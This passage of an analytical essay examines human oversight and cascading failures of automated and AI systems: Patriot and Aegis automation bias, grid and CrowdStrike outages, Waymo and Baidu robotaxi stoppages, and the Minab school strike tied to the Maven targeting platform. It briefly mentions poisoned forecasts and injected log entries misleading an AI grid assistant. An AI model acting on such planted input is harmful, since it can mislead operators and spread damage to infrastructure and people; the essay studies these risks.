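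A person had therefore made the decision that the second look required, without realising or remembering what the machine would do next. Hawley traces the accidents to habits that began with Patriot's apparent success in the 1991 Gulf War, when the Army came to trust automatic mode, assigned less experienced crews and gave them less training. Hawley had warned about such problems in 1992 and so has a personal interest in this account, but the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, also criticised Patriot's operating philosophy, procedures, displays and software.

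Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita compare Patriot with Aegis, a US Navy system with similar automatic functions. The Navy prefers people to make the decisions. Several qualified sailors help identify an approaching aircraft, and a 1991 training manual warns them that the identification equipment may be faulty.

Human reviewers can also cause an error by disregarding a system that is correct. In 1988 the USS Vincennes, which was fighting Iranian vessels at the time, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed nearly 300 people. According to the CSET report, the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified a civilian aircraft that was climbing, but the crew, under extreme stress, disregarded it and reported a military aircraft that was descending.

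The comparison shows that similar technology can contribute to opposite errors, depending partly on how an organisation trains and instructs its staff. It can't show which approach is safer, because the accidents happened in different wars and on different missions, and nobody has published how often crews correctly overruled either system.

### What the usual remedies achieve

Training is the most common proposal. The West Point results are encouraging, but Patriot shows how hard it is to train people for unusual cases. After 2003, the Army taught crews that the system could be wrong and how to question its identifications, and added incidents like those in Iraq to the training. Hawley reported in 2017 that similar errors still occurred in tests, especially when events departed from the script. The Army had not made training much longer, and operators moved to other jobs before they became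 truly proficient. Hawley recommends practising difficult cases instead of drilling standard procedures.

A short course on AI might even do harm. In Horowitz and Kahn's survey, people with a moderate background in AI relied on it more than people with almost none. The survey did not follow anyone as they learned, so it gives a reason to test such courses but does not prove that they do harm.

In the West Point study, cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when told that the adviser had undergone extensive testing and in 4.6% when told it was still in testing. The comparison group changed theirs at nearly the same rate in both cases. Telling people how well an organisation has tested a system may therefore help, provided they know how to use the information, which training could teach.

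Explanations of AI outputs have a mixed record of helping reviewers catch errors. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the best designs encourage people to question an output and verify it independently. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust. An explanation can be logical but rest on bad data, such as an outdated network map. The child protection workers received no explanation of individual scores, but they knew what information the model used and what it left out. Knowing this may be more useful than an explanation, because reviewers can see where to look for errors.

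Another option is a *cognitive forcing function*, a design that makes people think before they accept advice, for instance by asking them for their own answer first. This could reduce automation bias, but it could also make people cling to their first answer, as the pathologists did.

A mandatory second review can catch far fewer errors when both reviewers rely on the same information. If two reviewers each miss 30% of errors independently, together they miss only 9%, and the six wrong actions in the first row of the table would fall to 1.8. But if four of those six come from an outdated record that both reviewers use, the second reviewer will miss all four, plus about 0.6 of the other two, leaving 4.6 wrong actions. A second reviewer with a different source of information can catch more errors than several who look at the same screen.

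The experiments provide only weak evidence that slowing down helps. In the study of pathologists, time pressure did not make automation bias more frequent, though it may have made the resulting errors more severe. The study had few cases of automation bias, so it could easily have missed an effect on frequency. In Horowitz and Kahn's survey, people were about 3.5 percentage points more likely to change their answers after AI advice in the harder rounds. Those rounds varied both the time limit and how much of the aircraft was visible, so the result does not isolate the effect of time.

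Delay is also risky. After the second Patriot accident, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. The rule prevented further mistakes, but seeking permission was often too slow for ballistic missiles, and Hawley writes that it effectively took Patriot out of the fight. No more ballistic missiles came. A utility can usually wait a day before deciding when to service a pump, but an operator must respond to a spreading grid fault much sooner.

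Sometimes the best person to catch an error is the one it affects. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) argues that discussions of human oversight focus too much on the operator and too little on whether the person subject to a decision can understand and challenge it. If police stop someone over a cancelled warrant, that person may know the court cancelled it, and an officer who listens can call the court to check. People inside a building that an analyst has approved as a target have no chance to challenge the decision.

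## How one failure spreads to other systems

An AI error that reviewers miss can start a *cascade*, in which each failed part overloads the next or feeds it wrong information. It can do so by putting too much load on physical equipment or by becoming the input to other software. A failure can also hit many organisations at once, without spreading from one to another, if they all depend on the same model, vendor or cloud service.

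### Overload

Suppose three identical power lines run side by side into a city. Each can carry 100 units, and protective equipment disconnects (*trips*) any line that carries more. On a busy afternoon the city needs 240 units, so each line carries 80.

Engineers want to take one line out of service for repairs. An AI model forecasts that the city will need only 180 units that afternoon, or 60 per line. With one line out, the other two would carry 90 each without tripping, so the work looks safe. But demand reaches 240, so the two remaining lines have to carry 120 each. Both trip, and the city loses its whole supply.

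An error of the same size could have been harmless on a quieter day. If the model had forecast 120 units and the city had needed 180, the two lines would have held. The damage depends on how close the system already is to its limit. For *n* identical lines with a limit of *C*, the others survive the loss of one only if each normally carries no more than:

*C* × (*n* − 1) / *n*

With three lines, that is about 67 units each. Better forecasts let a utility run closer to such limits, which saves money but leaves less margin when a forecast is wrong.

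Grid operators usually plan so that the system can survive the loss of any single component. That rule would have stopped the repair even with the wrong forecast, because losing one of the two remaining lines would have put 180 units on the last one.

On 14 August 2003, about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power after lines in Ohio sagged into trees and tripped, which shifted their load onto other lines. The local company's alarm software had failed without its operators noticing. The regional coordinator's software for estimating the state of the grid was also out of action for much of the afternoon, partly because it lacked the current status of a line that had gone out of service. AI played no part, but stale data and an unnoticed software failure helped an ordinary fault spread.

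### Reuse of a wrong output

An electricity demand forecast often has several users. One program may use it to schedule power stations, another to plan maintenance, and a neighbouring utility to decide how much power it can import. If the forecast is too low, all three will make mistakes that are consistent with each other. An engineer who compares the maintenance plan with the power station schedule will find that they agree, but only because both are based on the same forecast.

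Correcting the forecast does not correct the decisions other programs have already based on it, so somebody has to find out which programs used it and what they did. For this reason, Thapa and colleagues argue that infrastructure operators should measure the total time from an AI system's unsafe behaviour to its containment, not just the time to detection. That total includes the time people need to check and interpret the alert, get approval to act and confirm that the action worked. If detection takes a second but approval takes an hour, a program that reads the forecast every five minutes will act on it about 12 more times.

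The reuse can also cause an overload. Thapa and colleagues describe a chain in which a poisoned forecast causes a dispatch error, protective relays trip one after another, and the outage spreads to several systems.

### Shared dependence

Engineers often install two protective channels, so that one can act if the other fails. Suppose each fails once in every 100 *demands*, the occasions when it has to act. If the failures are independent, both fail together once in every 10,000 demands (1/100 × 1/100).

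Now suppose a tenth of each channel's failures have a cause that disables both, such as a faulty power supply. The shared cause alone defeats the pair in 0.1 × 0.01 of demands, or once in 1,000. Occasionally both will also fail for separate reasons, so the full calculation is:

0.1 × 0.01 + (0.9 × 0.01)² ≈ 0.00108

That is about once in 925 demands, nearly 11 times as often as if the channels failed independently. The table shows how the result changes with the share of failures that have a common cause, assuming that a common cause disables every channel.

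| Share of failures with a common cause | Two channels all fail | Three channels all fail |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | Once in 10,000 | Once in 1,000,000 |
| **1%** | Once in about 5,000 | Once in about 9,900 |
| **10%** | Once in about 925 | Once in about 1,000 |
| **50%** | Once in about 200 | Once in about 200 |

Adding a third channel makes the system 100 times as reliable if no failures have a common cause, but it makes almost no difference if 10% of them do. In that case, the money would be better spent on making the channels less alike.

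The same reasoning applies if a utility uses one AI product to recommend actions and another to check them. Products with different names may contain the same underlying model or read the same outdated network map. For conventional equipment, engineers can estimate the share of failures with a common cause from long operating records, but few such records exist for AI models in control rooms.

The CrowdStrike outage shows how far a shared fault can reach, although AI did not cause it. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty configuration file to Windows computers that ran its software. The file made the software look for a 21st input value when its code supplied only 20, and the error crashed the computer. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines crashed, less than 1% of all Windows computers. But many belonged to airlines, hospitals and emergency call centres,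 because organisations that provide essential services are likely to buy this kind of protection. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but staff had to repair many of the machines by hand. A spare computer was no help if it had received the same file.

A failure at the internet company Cloudflare on 18 November 2025 involved AI more directly. ThousandEyes (2025), Cisco's network monitoring service, explains that a database query error doubled the size of a configuration file. The file exceeded a fixed limit and crashed the software that routes traffic, which disrupted X, OpenAI, Anthropic and many other services. A separate ThousandEyes analysis (2025) adds that machine-learning models, among other tools, used the file to estimate whether a visitor was a person or a bot. The models did not make a wrong judgement, but a control room that kept Anthropic's model as a backup for OpenAI's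 could have lost both at once, without knowing beforehand that they shared a supplier.

A flawed model shared by many operators could give all of them similar bad advice and, unlike software that crashes, keep running. Sharing a model also has advantages, since the vendor can correct a fault for every customer at once, and a small water company probably could not build a safer model itself. The case for using different models is therefore strongest where one system is supposed to catch another's errors.

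Pendleton and colleagues point out that utilities increasingly need AI, which itself needs data centres, electricity, water and telecommunications. A blackout could therefore disable an assistant that operators planned to use to restore power.

### San Francisco's stalled taxis

The best-documented cascade involving AI happened on roads. On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut off power to almost a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in the city, had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but a car would sometimes request confirmation from remote staff and wait for a reply before going.

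Waymo (2026) gave a timeline in a filing to California's utilities regulator. The first signals failed at about noon, and the cars had no notable problems for several hours. At about 5 pm the number of requests rose well above normal, and answers took longer. Some cars stood still at junctions while they waited. Waymo suspended its service at about 5.55 pm.

Such a system can fail suddenly because, as with the power lines, a modest increase in load matters little until it passes the limit. Suppose ten assistants can answer 20 requests a minute between them. If 18 arrive each minute, most cars get an answer quickly. If 22 arrive, the queue grows by two a minute. After an hour, 120 cars are waiting, and the newest request will take six minutes to reach an assistant.

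Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars operated in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. City officials and journalists have sometimes mistaken 1,593 for the number of cars. More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself, and some had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. Waymo said in an earlier account, *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), that its cars had successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day and that the outage itself was the main cause of the gridlock. Waymo has an interest in blaming the outage, but the explanation is plausible because police had to direct traffic by hand.

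The stationary cars affected people who had not chosen to use them. According to SFCTA, San Francisco's county transportation authority, at least three Waymo cars directly hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires. One was the substation fire that had caused the blackout, so the blackout's effects hindered the people dealing with its cause.

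Waymo's telephone line for emergency services was overloaded too. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that a 911 dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold. Waymo told city supervisors in March that it employed 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars nationwide. Since July 2026, a state law has required driverless-car companies to connect emergency services to a person within 30 seconds.

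The cars mostly recognised the dark signals correctly. The December jams arose mainly from a precaution that made cars contact the same office before crossing these junctions. Waymo had introduced it when its fleet was smaller, and it had worked in smaller outages. Waymo says its cars have 88% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than human drivers in San Francisco. The cars can make fewer dangerous mistakes than human drivers and still cause jams, because they all depend on the same office.

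In the commentary *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith, a legal scholar who studies automated driving, notes that some of the taxis were blocking others. Freeing one car could require moving another first, which is difficult if the company manages each car separately. Smith also speculates that a poor method of sorting requests might have made the delays compound. Waymo has confirmed the backlog but not that explanation.

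Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic signals and a way to mark a region as blacked out. According to *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026), the company can now send instructions to the fleet, so cars at dark signals don't need to contact an assistant. This removes a bottleneck but creates another shared dependence, because a mistaken instruction could reach every car in the region.

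The fleet has had other trouble in San Francisco since then. During holiday gridlock in July 2026, idling Waymo cars ran out of battery and blocked traffic for hours, which made the congestion worse (Trock, 2026, *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*). In November, several cars got stuck on flooded streets during a storm, a problem that a fix for dark traffic signals would not address. The stuck cars caused traffic jams, and Waymo paused its service again (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*).

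### The Wuhan stoppage

On the evening of 31 March 2026, at least 100 driverless taxis from the Chinese company Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped on the roads of Wuhan. Reuters (2026) reported the next day that police blamed a "system failure". Police also said nobody was injured, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026), a Chinese report on the service's partial return in August. Baidu had not published the cause by early September.

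A Chinese commentary, 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), says the cars lost their connection to Baidu's cloud service and stopped where they were, as their safety strategy required. Officials have not confirmed this explanation, although FintecDaily quotes a passenger who heard from customer service that there was a network fault. The commentary adds that vehicles behind the taxis crashed into some of them, and that one passenger was stuck on an elevated road for nearly two hours.

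If a lost connection did stop the roughly 100 cars in Wuhan, the incident is a purer example of common-cause failure than San Francisco, because no car had to overload or mislead another. Stopping is sensible for one faulty car on a quiet street but dangerous for a whole fleet on main roads. A draft Chinese safety standard completed in June would require automated cars to handle a lost connection without relying on remote help.

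Baidu's outage also affected its competitors. China suspended new permits for autonomous vehicles, according to The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026), and shares in rivals Pony AI and WeRide fell by about 2%. Regulators later resumed issuing permits in some cities after a safety review (AutoTechInsight's *Mainland China resumes issuing robo-taxi permits after safety review*). Pausing permits makes sense if other fleets might have the same weakness, but one company's fault can then delay services that have not failed.

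### Normal accidents

In his 1984 book *Normal Accidents*, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems will eventually have serious accidents even if every part is well made and the staff are competent. He called these accidents "normal" because they follow from how the system is built, not because they happen often. A system is prone to them when its parts interact in complex ways and are *tightly coupled*. Complex interactions let small faults combine in ways nobody foresaw. Tight coupling means that one event quickly leads to the next, with little slack or time to step in.

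Sharma and Pursiainen apply this idea to AI in infrastructure. They warn that small disruptions can grow out of proportion as they pass through a network, and that problems in electricity and information technology often spread to other sectors. San Francisco is a good example, because a cautious rule, a limited number of assistants and a blackout were each manageable but together blocked streets.

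Perrow also argued that safety devices can cause accidents by making a system more complex. Thapa and colleagues similarly argue that AI systems protecting infrastructure might react to one another and amplify a disturbance. Suppose two neighbouring grids each use software that disconnects its grid from the other at the first sign of instability. When the first grid disconnects, the second grid's software could classify the disconnection as instability.

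Other researchers have replied that some organisations, such as those in air traffic control, run complex, tightly coupled systems with very few accidents through constant training and close attention to small faults. Perrow's theory is also hard to test, because it is easy to call a system complex and tightly coupled after it has failed. It is more useful as design advice. Waymo could not prevent the blackout, but it could have given its cars more ways to cope without an immediate answer.

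### The CSIRO account and the evidence for it

In an account published in August 2026, Thapa and colleagues at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, divide the risk from general-purpose AI in infrastructure into five parts, which they illustrate with their hypothetical electricity grid assistant. The table compares each part of that scenario with what has actually happened.

| Part of the risk | In the hypothetical grid scenario | Evidence with AI |
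|---|---|---|
| **Capability emergence:** AI gives attackers and defenders new abilities | An adversary uses AI to tailor the attack | Observed when an intruder used AI against Monterrey's water utility |
| **Infiltration pathways:** a flaw enters through data, models or suppliers | Someone corrupts a document or model update that the assistant relies on | Shown in experiments, such as Shah's tests with injected log entries |
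| **Cross-system propagation:** the failure spreads | The switching action puts stress on neighbouring systems, and other tools reuse the bad information | Observed on San Francisco's roads, but not in a grid |
| **Control authority:** people may be unable to intervene in practice | A hurried operator accepts plausible advice | Shown in experiments on automation bias; in San Francisco, remote staff could not answer in time |
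| **Response capacity:** the organisation may be unable to contain the failure | Nobody is sure whether the vendor or the grid operator should act | Observed in the 53-minute wait on Waymo's emergency line |

The five parts can occur together or in a different order. They show why fixing one part may not be enough. For example, blocking the corrupted document would prevent this attack, but if an honest mistake led to the same bad advice, the operator would still be short of time and the neighbouring systems would still be under stress.

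The evidence is weakest on how failures spread. Of the 226 sources that Thapa and colleagues kept after screening, 157 relate to new capabilities and only 23 to propagation between systems. These figures reflect how much researchers have written about each topic, not how often each occurs. Thapa and colleagues describe the evidence on propagation as sparse and note that cascades between sectors are hard to observe.

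The grid scenario also differs from the San Francisco case because it starts with a wrong AI recommendation. In San Francisco, a fire caused the initial disruption, which AI-driven cars then spread. There seems to be no public case of a wrong AI recommendation setting off a cascade between utilities, or of one flaw in a shared model causing the same harmful action at several of them. A familiar worry is that software will automatically reuse another program's wrong AI output, but this too lacks a well-documented case with physical consequences.

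The lack of known cases is only mildly reassuring, because if the same model misled five utilities, each might log an operator error or an equipment fault, and without good records nobody would connect the five incidents.

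## Defence: from an intelligence record to a strike

Armed forces rarely publish what went wrong in an attack, but journalists have traced one American strike back to an outdated intelligence record. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, the strike destroyed a primary school in the city of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The building had once been part of a base of the Revolutionary Guard, an elite branch of Iran's armed forces, and the US target database still listed it as military.

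### The steps of a strike

American forces distinguish two kinds of target. Planners choose a *deliberate target* in advance, often a fixed site such as a base or factory. A *dynamic target*, such as a moving missile launcher, turns up during the fighting, so people may have only minutes to go through the same steps.

"Maven" refers to two things. Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017, includes *computer vision* models that find and label objects in images and video. The Maven Smart System is the Palantir platform that displays those detections alongside other intelligence and helps people plan attacks. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the platform using public demonstrations, interviews and unpublished Palantir documents. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026)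 describes how people check deliberate targets. The table draws mainly on these two sources.

| Step | What Maven does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| **Collection** | Merges drone video, satellite images, radar, intercepted signals and documents on one map | Direct the sensors and write the intelligence records |
| **Identification** | Draws a box around possible targets in an image | Check the label and decide what the object is |
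| **Target list** | Suggests targets and helps rank them | Add and remove sites, over decades in some cases |
| **Validation** | Shows the available intelligence in one place | Confirm that the site is still what the list says and that attacking it is lawful |
| **Weapon choice** | Ranks the available options by distance, fuel and time to strike | Choose one |
| **Approval** | Presents the plan | A commander decides |
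| **Strike** | Passes on the order | Crews launch the weapon |
| **Assessment** | Displays new images of the site | Analysts work out what the weapon hit and what it achieved |

Maven is therefore a decision support system, though a very broad one. At the time of the Minab strike it also included a language model, Anthropic's Claude, which could summarise documents, answer analysts' questions and look for patterns in thousands of detections.

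Most published measures of Maven's performance concern speed. CSIS cites an assessment of exercises in 2023 and 2024 in which about 20 soldiers using Maven matched the output of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people used in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. An anonymous official told the journalist Katrina Manson, who wrote a book on Project Maven, that computer vision makes targeting ten times faster and that language models make it another five times faster. These figures don't measure how many of the targets were correct.

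Speed could improve accuracy if people used the time they saved to check each target more carefully. Drew Cukor, Project Maven's founding director, said analysts once spent 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. But commanders can also use the time to attack more targets. On the first day in Iran, American forces struck more than 1,000 targets, which CSIS says is ten times what was possible before the Maven Smart System.

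### The morning at Minab

The Associated Press (AP) reconstructed the attack from satellite images, video and interviews in *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*, which The Philadelphia Inquirer carried. Bombs began falling on Tehran at about 9.40 am. When the news reached Minab, the school's staff phoned parents and asked them to collect their children. One father collected his son and heard the explosions ten minutes later. He had offered a lift to two young relatives, who said their own father was on his way.

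Accounts differ on how many missiles hit the school. Bloomberg counted two Tomahawk cruise missiles hitting the school and its grounds. The legal analysis site Just Security describes three hits on the compound. It says the second hit a prayer room where the principal had reportedly moved pupils after the first. The AP found damage to at least five buildings in the compound but could not establish how many weapons struck the school itself.

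Estimates of the death toll range from 157 to nearly 200. The most careful count is by Airwars, a London group that tracks civilian harm in conflicts. According to the AP, Airwars identified 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children aged 13 or under, and puts the total between 157 and 168. Michigan Public's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) gives at least 165, Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026) gives about 180, and a later Bloomberg report gives nearly 200, including 120 children.

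Some of the confusion concerns the number 168, which Iranian state media popularised. The AP treats it as the total death toll, but CNN says state media reported 168 children and 14 adults killed, or 182 people. The AP's version matches the top of Airwars' range, while CNN's would mean that Airwars has failed to identify dozens of children.

### How the school stayed on the target list

The first two steps of the process worked. Satellites photographed the site, and the pictures showed that it had changed. The New York Times (2026) reviewed images showing that a fence went up between the school and the base between 2013 and 2016. The watchtowers near the building disappeared, three public entrances opened, and someone painted the walls blue and pink and marked out a sports field on the asphalt.

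An American analyst noticed the changes at the site and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool in 2019, Manson reported for Bloomberg in June 2026, in an article that InoSMI published in Russian translation. The tool was not connected to the official database from which the US military develops targets, so the note never reached the commanders. Other people examined the site repeatedly in the following years, but nobody corrected the target database.

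The gap extended beyond Minab. At least two of the databases where analysts record what they see in images have never been linked to the official one, MIDB, which dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual entry. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that MIDB's automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule, and that the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020.

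The Defense Intelligence Agency's code still labelled the school as a military target when the agency passed the outdated record to US Central Command (CENTCOM), the headquarters running the war. Officers there reportedly turned the record into coordinates without checking it against current images, according to Just Security.

The Pentagon's *no-strike lists* might have stopped the strike on the school in Minab. They name protected places such as schools, hospitals and mosques, so a building can be flagged even if it is on a target list. Wes Bryant, who worked in the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, told the AP that people there knew the no-strike list was out of date. The office was working on it until Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, cut its staff. The cuts removed a chance to catch the mistake, but the office might not have reached Minab in time anyway. The school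 had already been missing from the target database for years when Congress ordered the office's creation in 2022.

In September, Bloomberg published a second investigation, based on officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased inquiry and summarised in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026). Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's orders cut civilian-harm staff across the department by about 90%, to fewer than 20 people. CENTCOM's team went from ten people to one, and no civilian-harm specialist reviewed the Minab site before the strike.

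### Warnings and tempo

Even so, commanders had reason to doubt the record. Cohen writes in the CNN report *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that senior commanders bypassed database warnings that intelligence on potential Iranian targets was severely out of date. Two sources said the commanders did so for "expediency," in a rush to supply targets at the start of the war. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that the platform used to develop targets had built-in alerts telling staff to reverify old intelligence.

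The military also had a formal check available called *target vetting*, in which analysts confirm that the intelligence behind a target is accurate. The Decoder reports that this step is optional under US doctrine. One former senior intelligence official called it unthinkable for a commander to skip it on the first day of a campaign. CENTCOM reviewed its targets before the war, but it remains unclear whether it vetted them.

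The number of targets made any check harder. A thousand targets in 24 hours averages one every 86 seconds across the whole force. That rate doesn't measure how long anyone spent on each target, because many people worked in parallel and much of the preparation came earlier. If 100 people had each spent a 12-hour shift checking that day's list, they would have had an average of 72 minutes per target. People outside the military still don't know how many people checked the list or for how long.

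An earlier effort suggests that proper checking is slow. As relations with North Korea worsened in 2017, intelligence agencies set out to update several thousand old records of targets there with new images and other intelligence. According to InoSMI's translation, updating the critical information took more than a year. CENTCOM could not have done the same for Iran in the last days of February, when, according to Bloomberg, staff received the order for an extensive assault.

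However, the rush explains only why the last checks failed. Seven years passed between the analyst's note and the missile strike, and nobody was in a hurry for nearly all of that time. A slower first day might have saved the school, but the false record would have remained for the next planner to use.

### People, data or AI

Some critics blamed AI within days, partly because of reports that the military was using Claude. Less than three weeks after the strike, former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign told Albergotti that humans were at fault. The base was a deliberate target that had probably been on a list for years, whereas the military mostly uses AI to find targets that are unknown or moving. The mistake was an uncorrected record, which could have happened without AI.

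Mistaken strikes have happened without Maven operating on this scale. Crootof (2026) compares Minab with two American attacks in Afghanistan. One hit a medical facility in 2015 and killed at least 42 people, and the other hit misidentified individuals in 2021 and killed ten civilians.

These officials also think AI might have prevented the disaster. Software can compare old and new satellite images far faster than people can, and it can search the internet for a school at a given location. Reuters found this school in Iranian business listings. Some targeting experts in Manson's June report suggest automatically comparing targets with public services such as Google Maps and sending any mismatch to a person.

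Bloomberg's September investigation attributes a larger share of the blame to AI. Officials involved in the inquiry said that overreliance on AI contributed to the strike, along with flawed intelligence, old images and staff cuts. Maven had reduced hours of work to minutes. Some CENTCOM staff reportedly expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence about Minab, and it did not. That would be automation bias. Erfan's headline goes further than these findings, in which AI is one cause among several.

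Palantir rejects the criticism. It told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies," and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, though, it gave Maven new functions that recheck the underlying intelligence, look for reasons to disqualify a target and flag inconsistencies that people missed.

Erfan treats that update as a fix for the gap that investigators described. The update shows that such a check was feasible, but not that Maven was supposed to perform it in February. A company may add a safeguard after an accident without having caused it. The more damaging possibility is that the users and the supplier had different ideas about what the product did. If a buyer thinks the software checks the data and the supplier thinks the buyer does, the data may go unchecked.

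The two explanations can both be true. People created the false record and failed to correct it, and reliance on Maven may have removed a late chance to notice the error. Whether Maven's speed contributed to the deaths depends on what the staff would have done without the software. It did contribute if they would have spent hours on the site and looked at a recent picture. If they would have read the same database entry more slowly, Maven made little difference, except that a slower process might not have reached Minab that day.

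The evidence for stale data is much stronger than the evidence against Maven. Several news organisations report that the record was out of date, and satellite images confirm that the building had changed. The claim about overreliance rests on anonymous officials describing an unpublished document. Those officials were still better placed than Albergotti's sources, who spoke in March, before the inquiry submitted its findings.

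CNN's reporting also raises doubt about whether Palantir's new function would help. If commanders ignored alerts telling them to verify old intelligence, the function might only produce more alerts for them to ignore. A stronger design would keep a target with old intelligence off the approved list until someone had examined a recent image, although commanders would have fewer targets on the first day.

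### The unfinished assessment

The last step, damage assessment, should reveal errors so that people can correct them before the next strike. The US military does this in three stages. In the first two, analysts establish whether the weapon hit its intended target and how much damage it did. In the third, they review all the relevant imagery and other intelligence to judge what happened and how the strike affected the wider mission.

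According to Cohen, analysts finished the first two stages within a week and found that the United States was responsible. By early July, nobody had ordered the third stage, which the Defense Intelligence Agency normally carries out soon after any noteworthy strike. Three sources said CENTCOM was restricting access to the investigators' findings, even though commanders still striking Iran could have used them to avoid similar mistakes. A US official disagreed, saying an independent inquiry had replaced the third stage because the case needed a more thorough examination.

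An Air Force general from outside CENTCOM led that inquiry and submitted the findings in April. CENTCOM's commander said in May that the inquiry was "coming to an end." *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reports that members of Congress called in July for the findings to be published. According to *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (Crust News, 2026), Bloomberg learned in October that Hegseth's advisers had told staff not to expect a release until after 3 November. There is no sign that the Pentagon has published the findings since.

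By comparison, the Pentagon accepted responsibility for the 2021 Kabul strike in less than a month. President Trump has said he doubts anyone will be able to establish what happened in Minab, though he accepted that old intelligence or an American mistake was possible.

### How accurate Maven is

Maven's computer vision correctly identified objects about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, according to Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024 and Air Force Times cites. In bad weather or poor visibility, its accuracy fell below 30%. According to Manson's book, the first models' accuracy was below 30% in unfamiliar terrain with uncertain conditions, and at times below 10%.

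A lower accuracy rate matters more when software also works faster. Suppose a team of analysts identifies 100 objects and gets 84% right, which leaves 16 errors. Software that identifies 1,000 objects in the same time and gets 60% right makes 400 errors. Reviewers would have to catch 96% of them to bring the total down to 16.

The published percentages also don't separate missed targets from false identifications, so they can't show how dangerous Maven's mistakes are to civilians. If the software overlooks a tank, the tank may survive, but if it labels a bus as a missile launcher, people on the bus may die.

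These numbers are at least two years old and are a poor guide to the current models. The military has since added language models and many more sources of data, and has spread Maven through every service. CSIS writes that Maven's performance has "improved dramatically" since the exercises of 2023 and 2024, but it supports this with evidence of speed and wider use and gives no newer accuracy rate.

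Object recognition would have made little difference at Minab. The missiles hit the intended building, but the school had been mistaken for something else. A model that recognised every building in Iran perfectly could have made the same error unless someone had also asked it to look for signs of a school, such as a playground.

### A vehicle at Barisha

A strike in Syria in October 2019 illustrates the same limit. That month, American special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the village of Barisha. Maven's part in the operation became public only this year. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) describes it, drawing on Manson's book.

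Most of the American surveillance was focused on the compound. Maven's software detected a vehicle about 300 metres away that the human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. A passenger called Barakat lost his right arm and some of the use of his left hand. Both friends travelling with him died. Barakat told the American broadcaster NPR that they were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press.

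The software correctly detected a vehicle that people had overlooked, but detecting a vehicle does not establish who is inside. The US military rejected Barakat's claim of harm. It opened a second review after NPR investigated, but has never released the results. If Barakat's account is accurate, the detection led to the deaths of two civilians, yet it would count as correct in Maven's accuracy statistics.

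### Strikes in Somalia

Airwars has also looked for an effect across a whole campaign, in a joint investigation with The Intercept. Shabibi compared the two years before the military introduced Maven in Somalia in December 2017 with the two years after. Bot Mutiny's summary of the investigation, *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026), gives the figures.

| | Two years before | Two years after |
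|---|---|---|
| **Alleged US strikes** | 64 | 153 |
| **Minimum civilian deaths** | 25 | 79 |
| **Deaths per strike** | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| **Strikes that reportedly harmed civilians** | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the additional deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The increase in strikes therefore accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher death rate per strike accounts for the other 19.

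Maven may not have caused either part of the increase. Shortly before it arrived, the Trump administration declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities." Until then, commanders had needed near certainty that their target was present and that civilians would be safe. The administration loosened those rules, let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and made more use of private contractors. Any of these changes could have increased both strikes and civilian deaths without AI.

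More strikes would also be consistent with Maven's purpose, which was partly to find more targets and attack them sooner. But comparing two periods in one country cannot separate Maven's effect from that of the new rules, and The Intercept accepts that the data are inconclusive. Its narrower claim, that there is no evidence Maven made strikes more accurate or reduced harm, is easier to defend.

### Which strikes used AI

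A better study would compare strikes that used AI with similar strikes that did not:

*effect of AI = civilian harm per AI-assisted strike − civilian harm per comparable strike without AI*

Both terms require knowing which strikes belong in which group. The US military says it does not know this for at least some of its past strikes.

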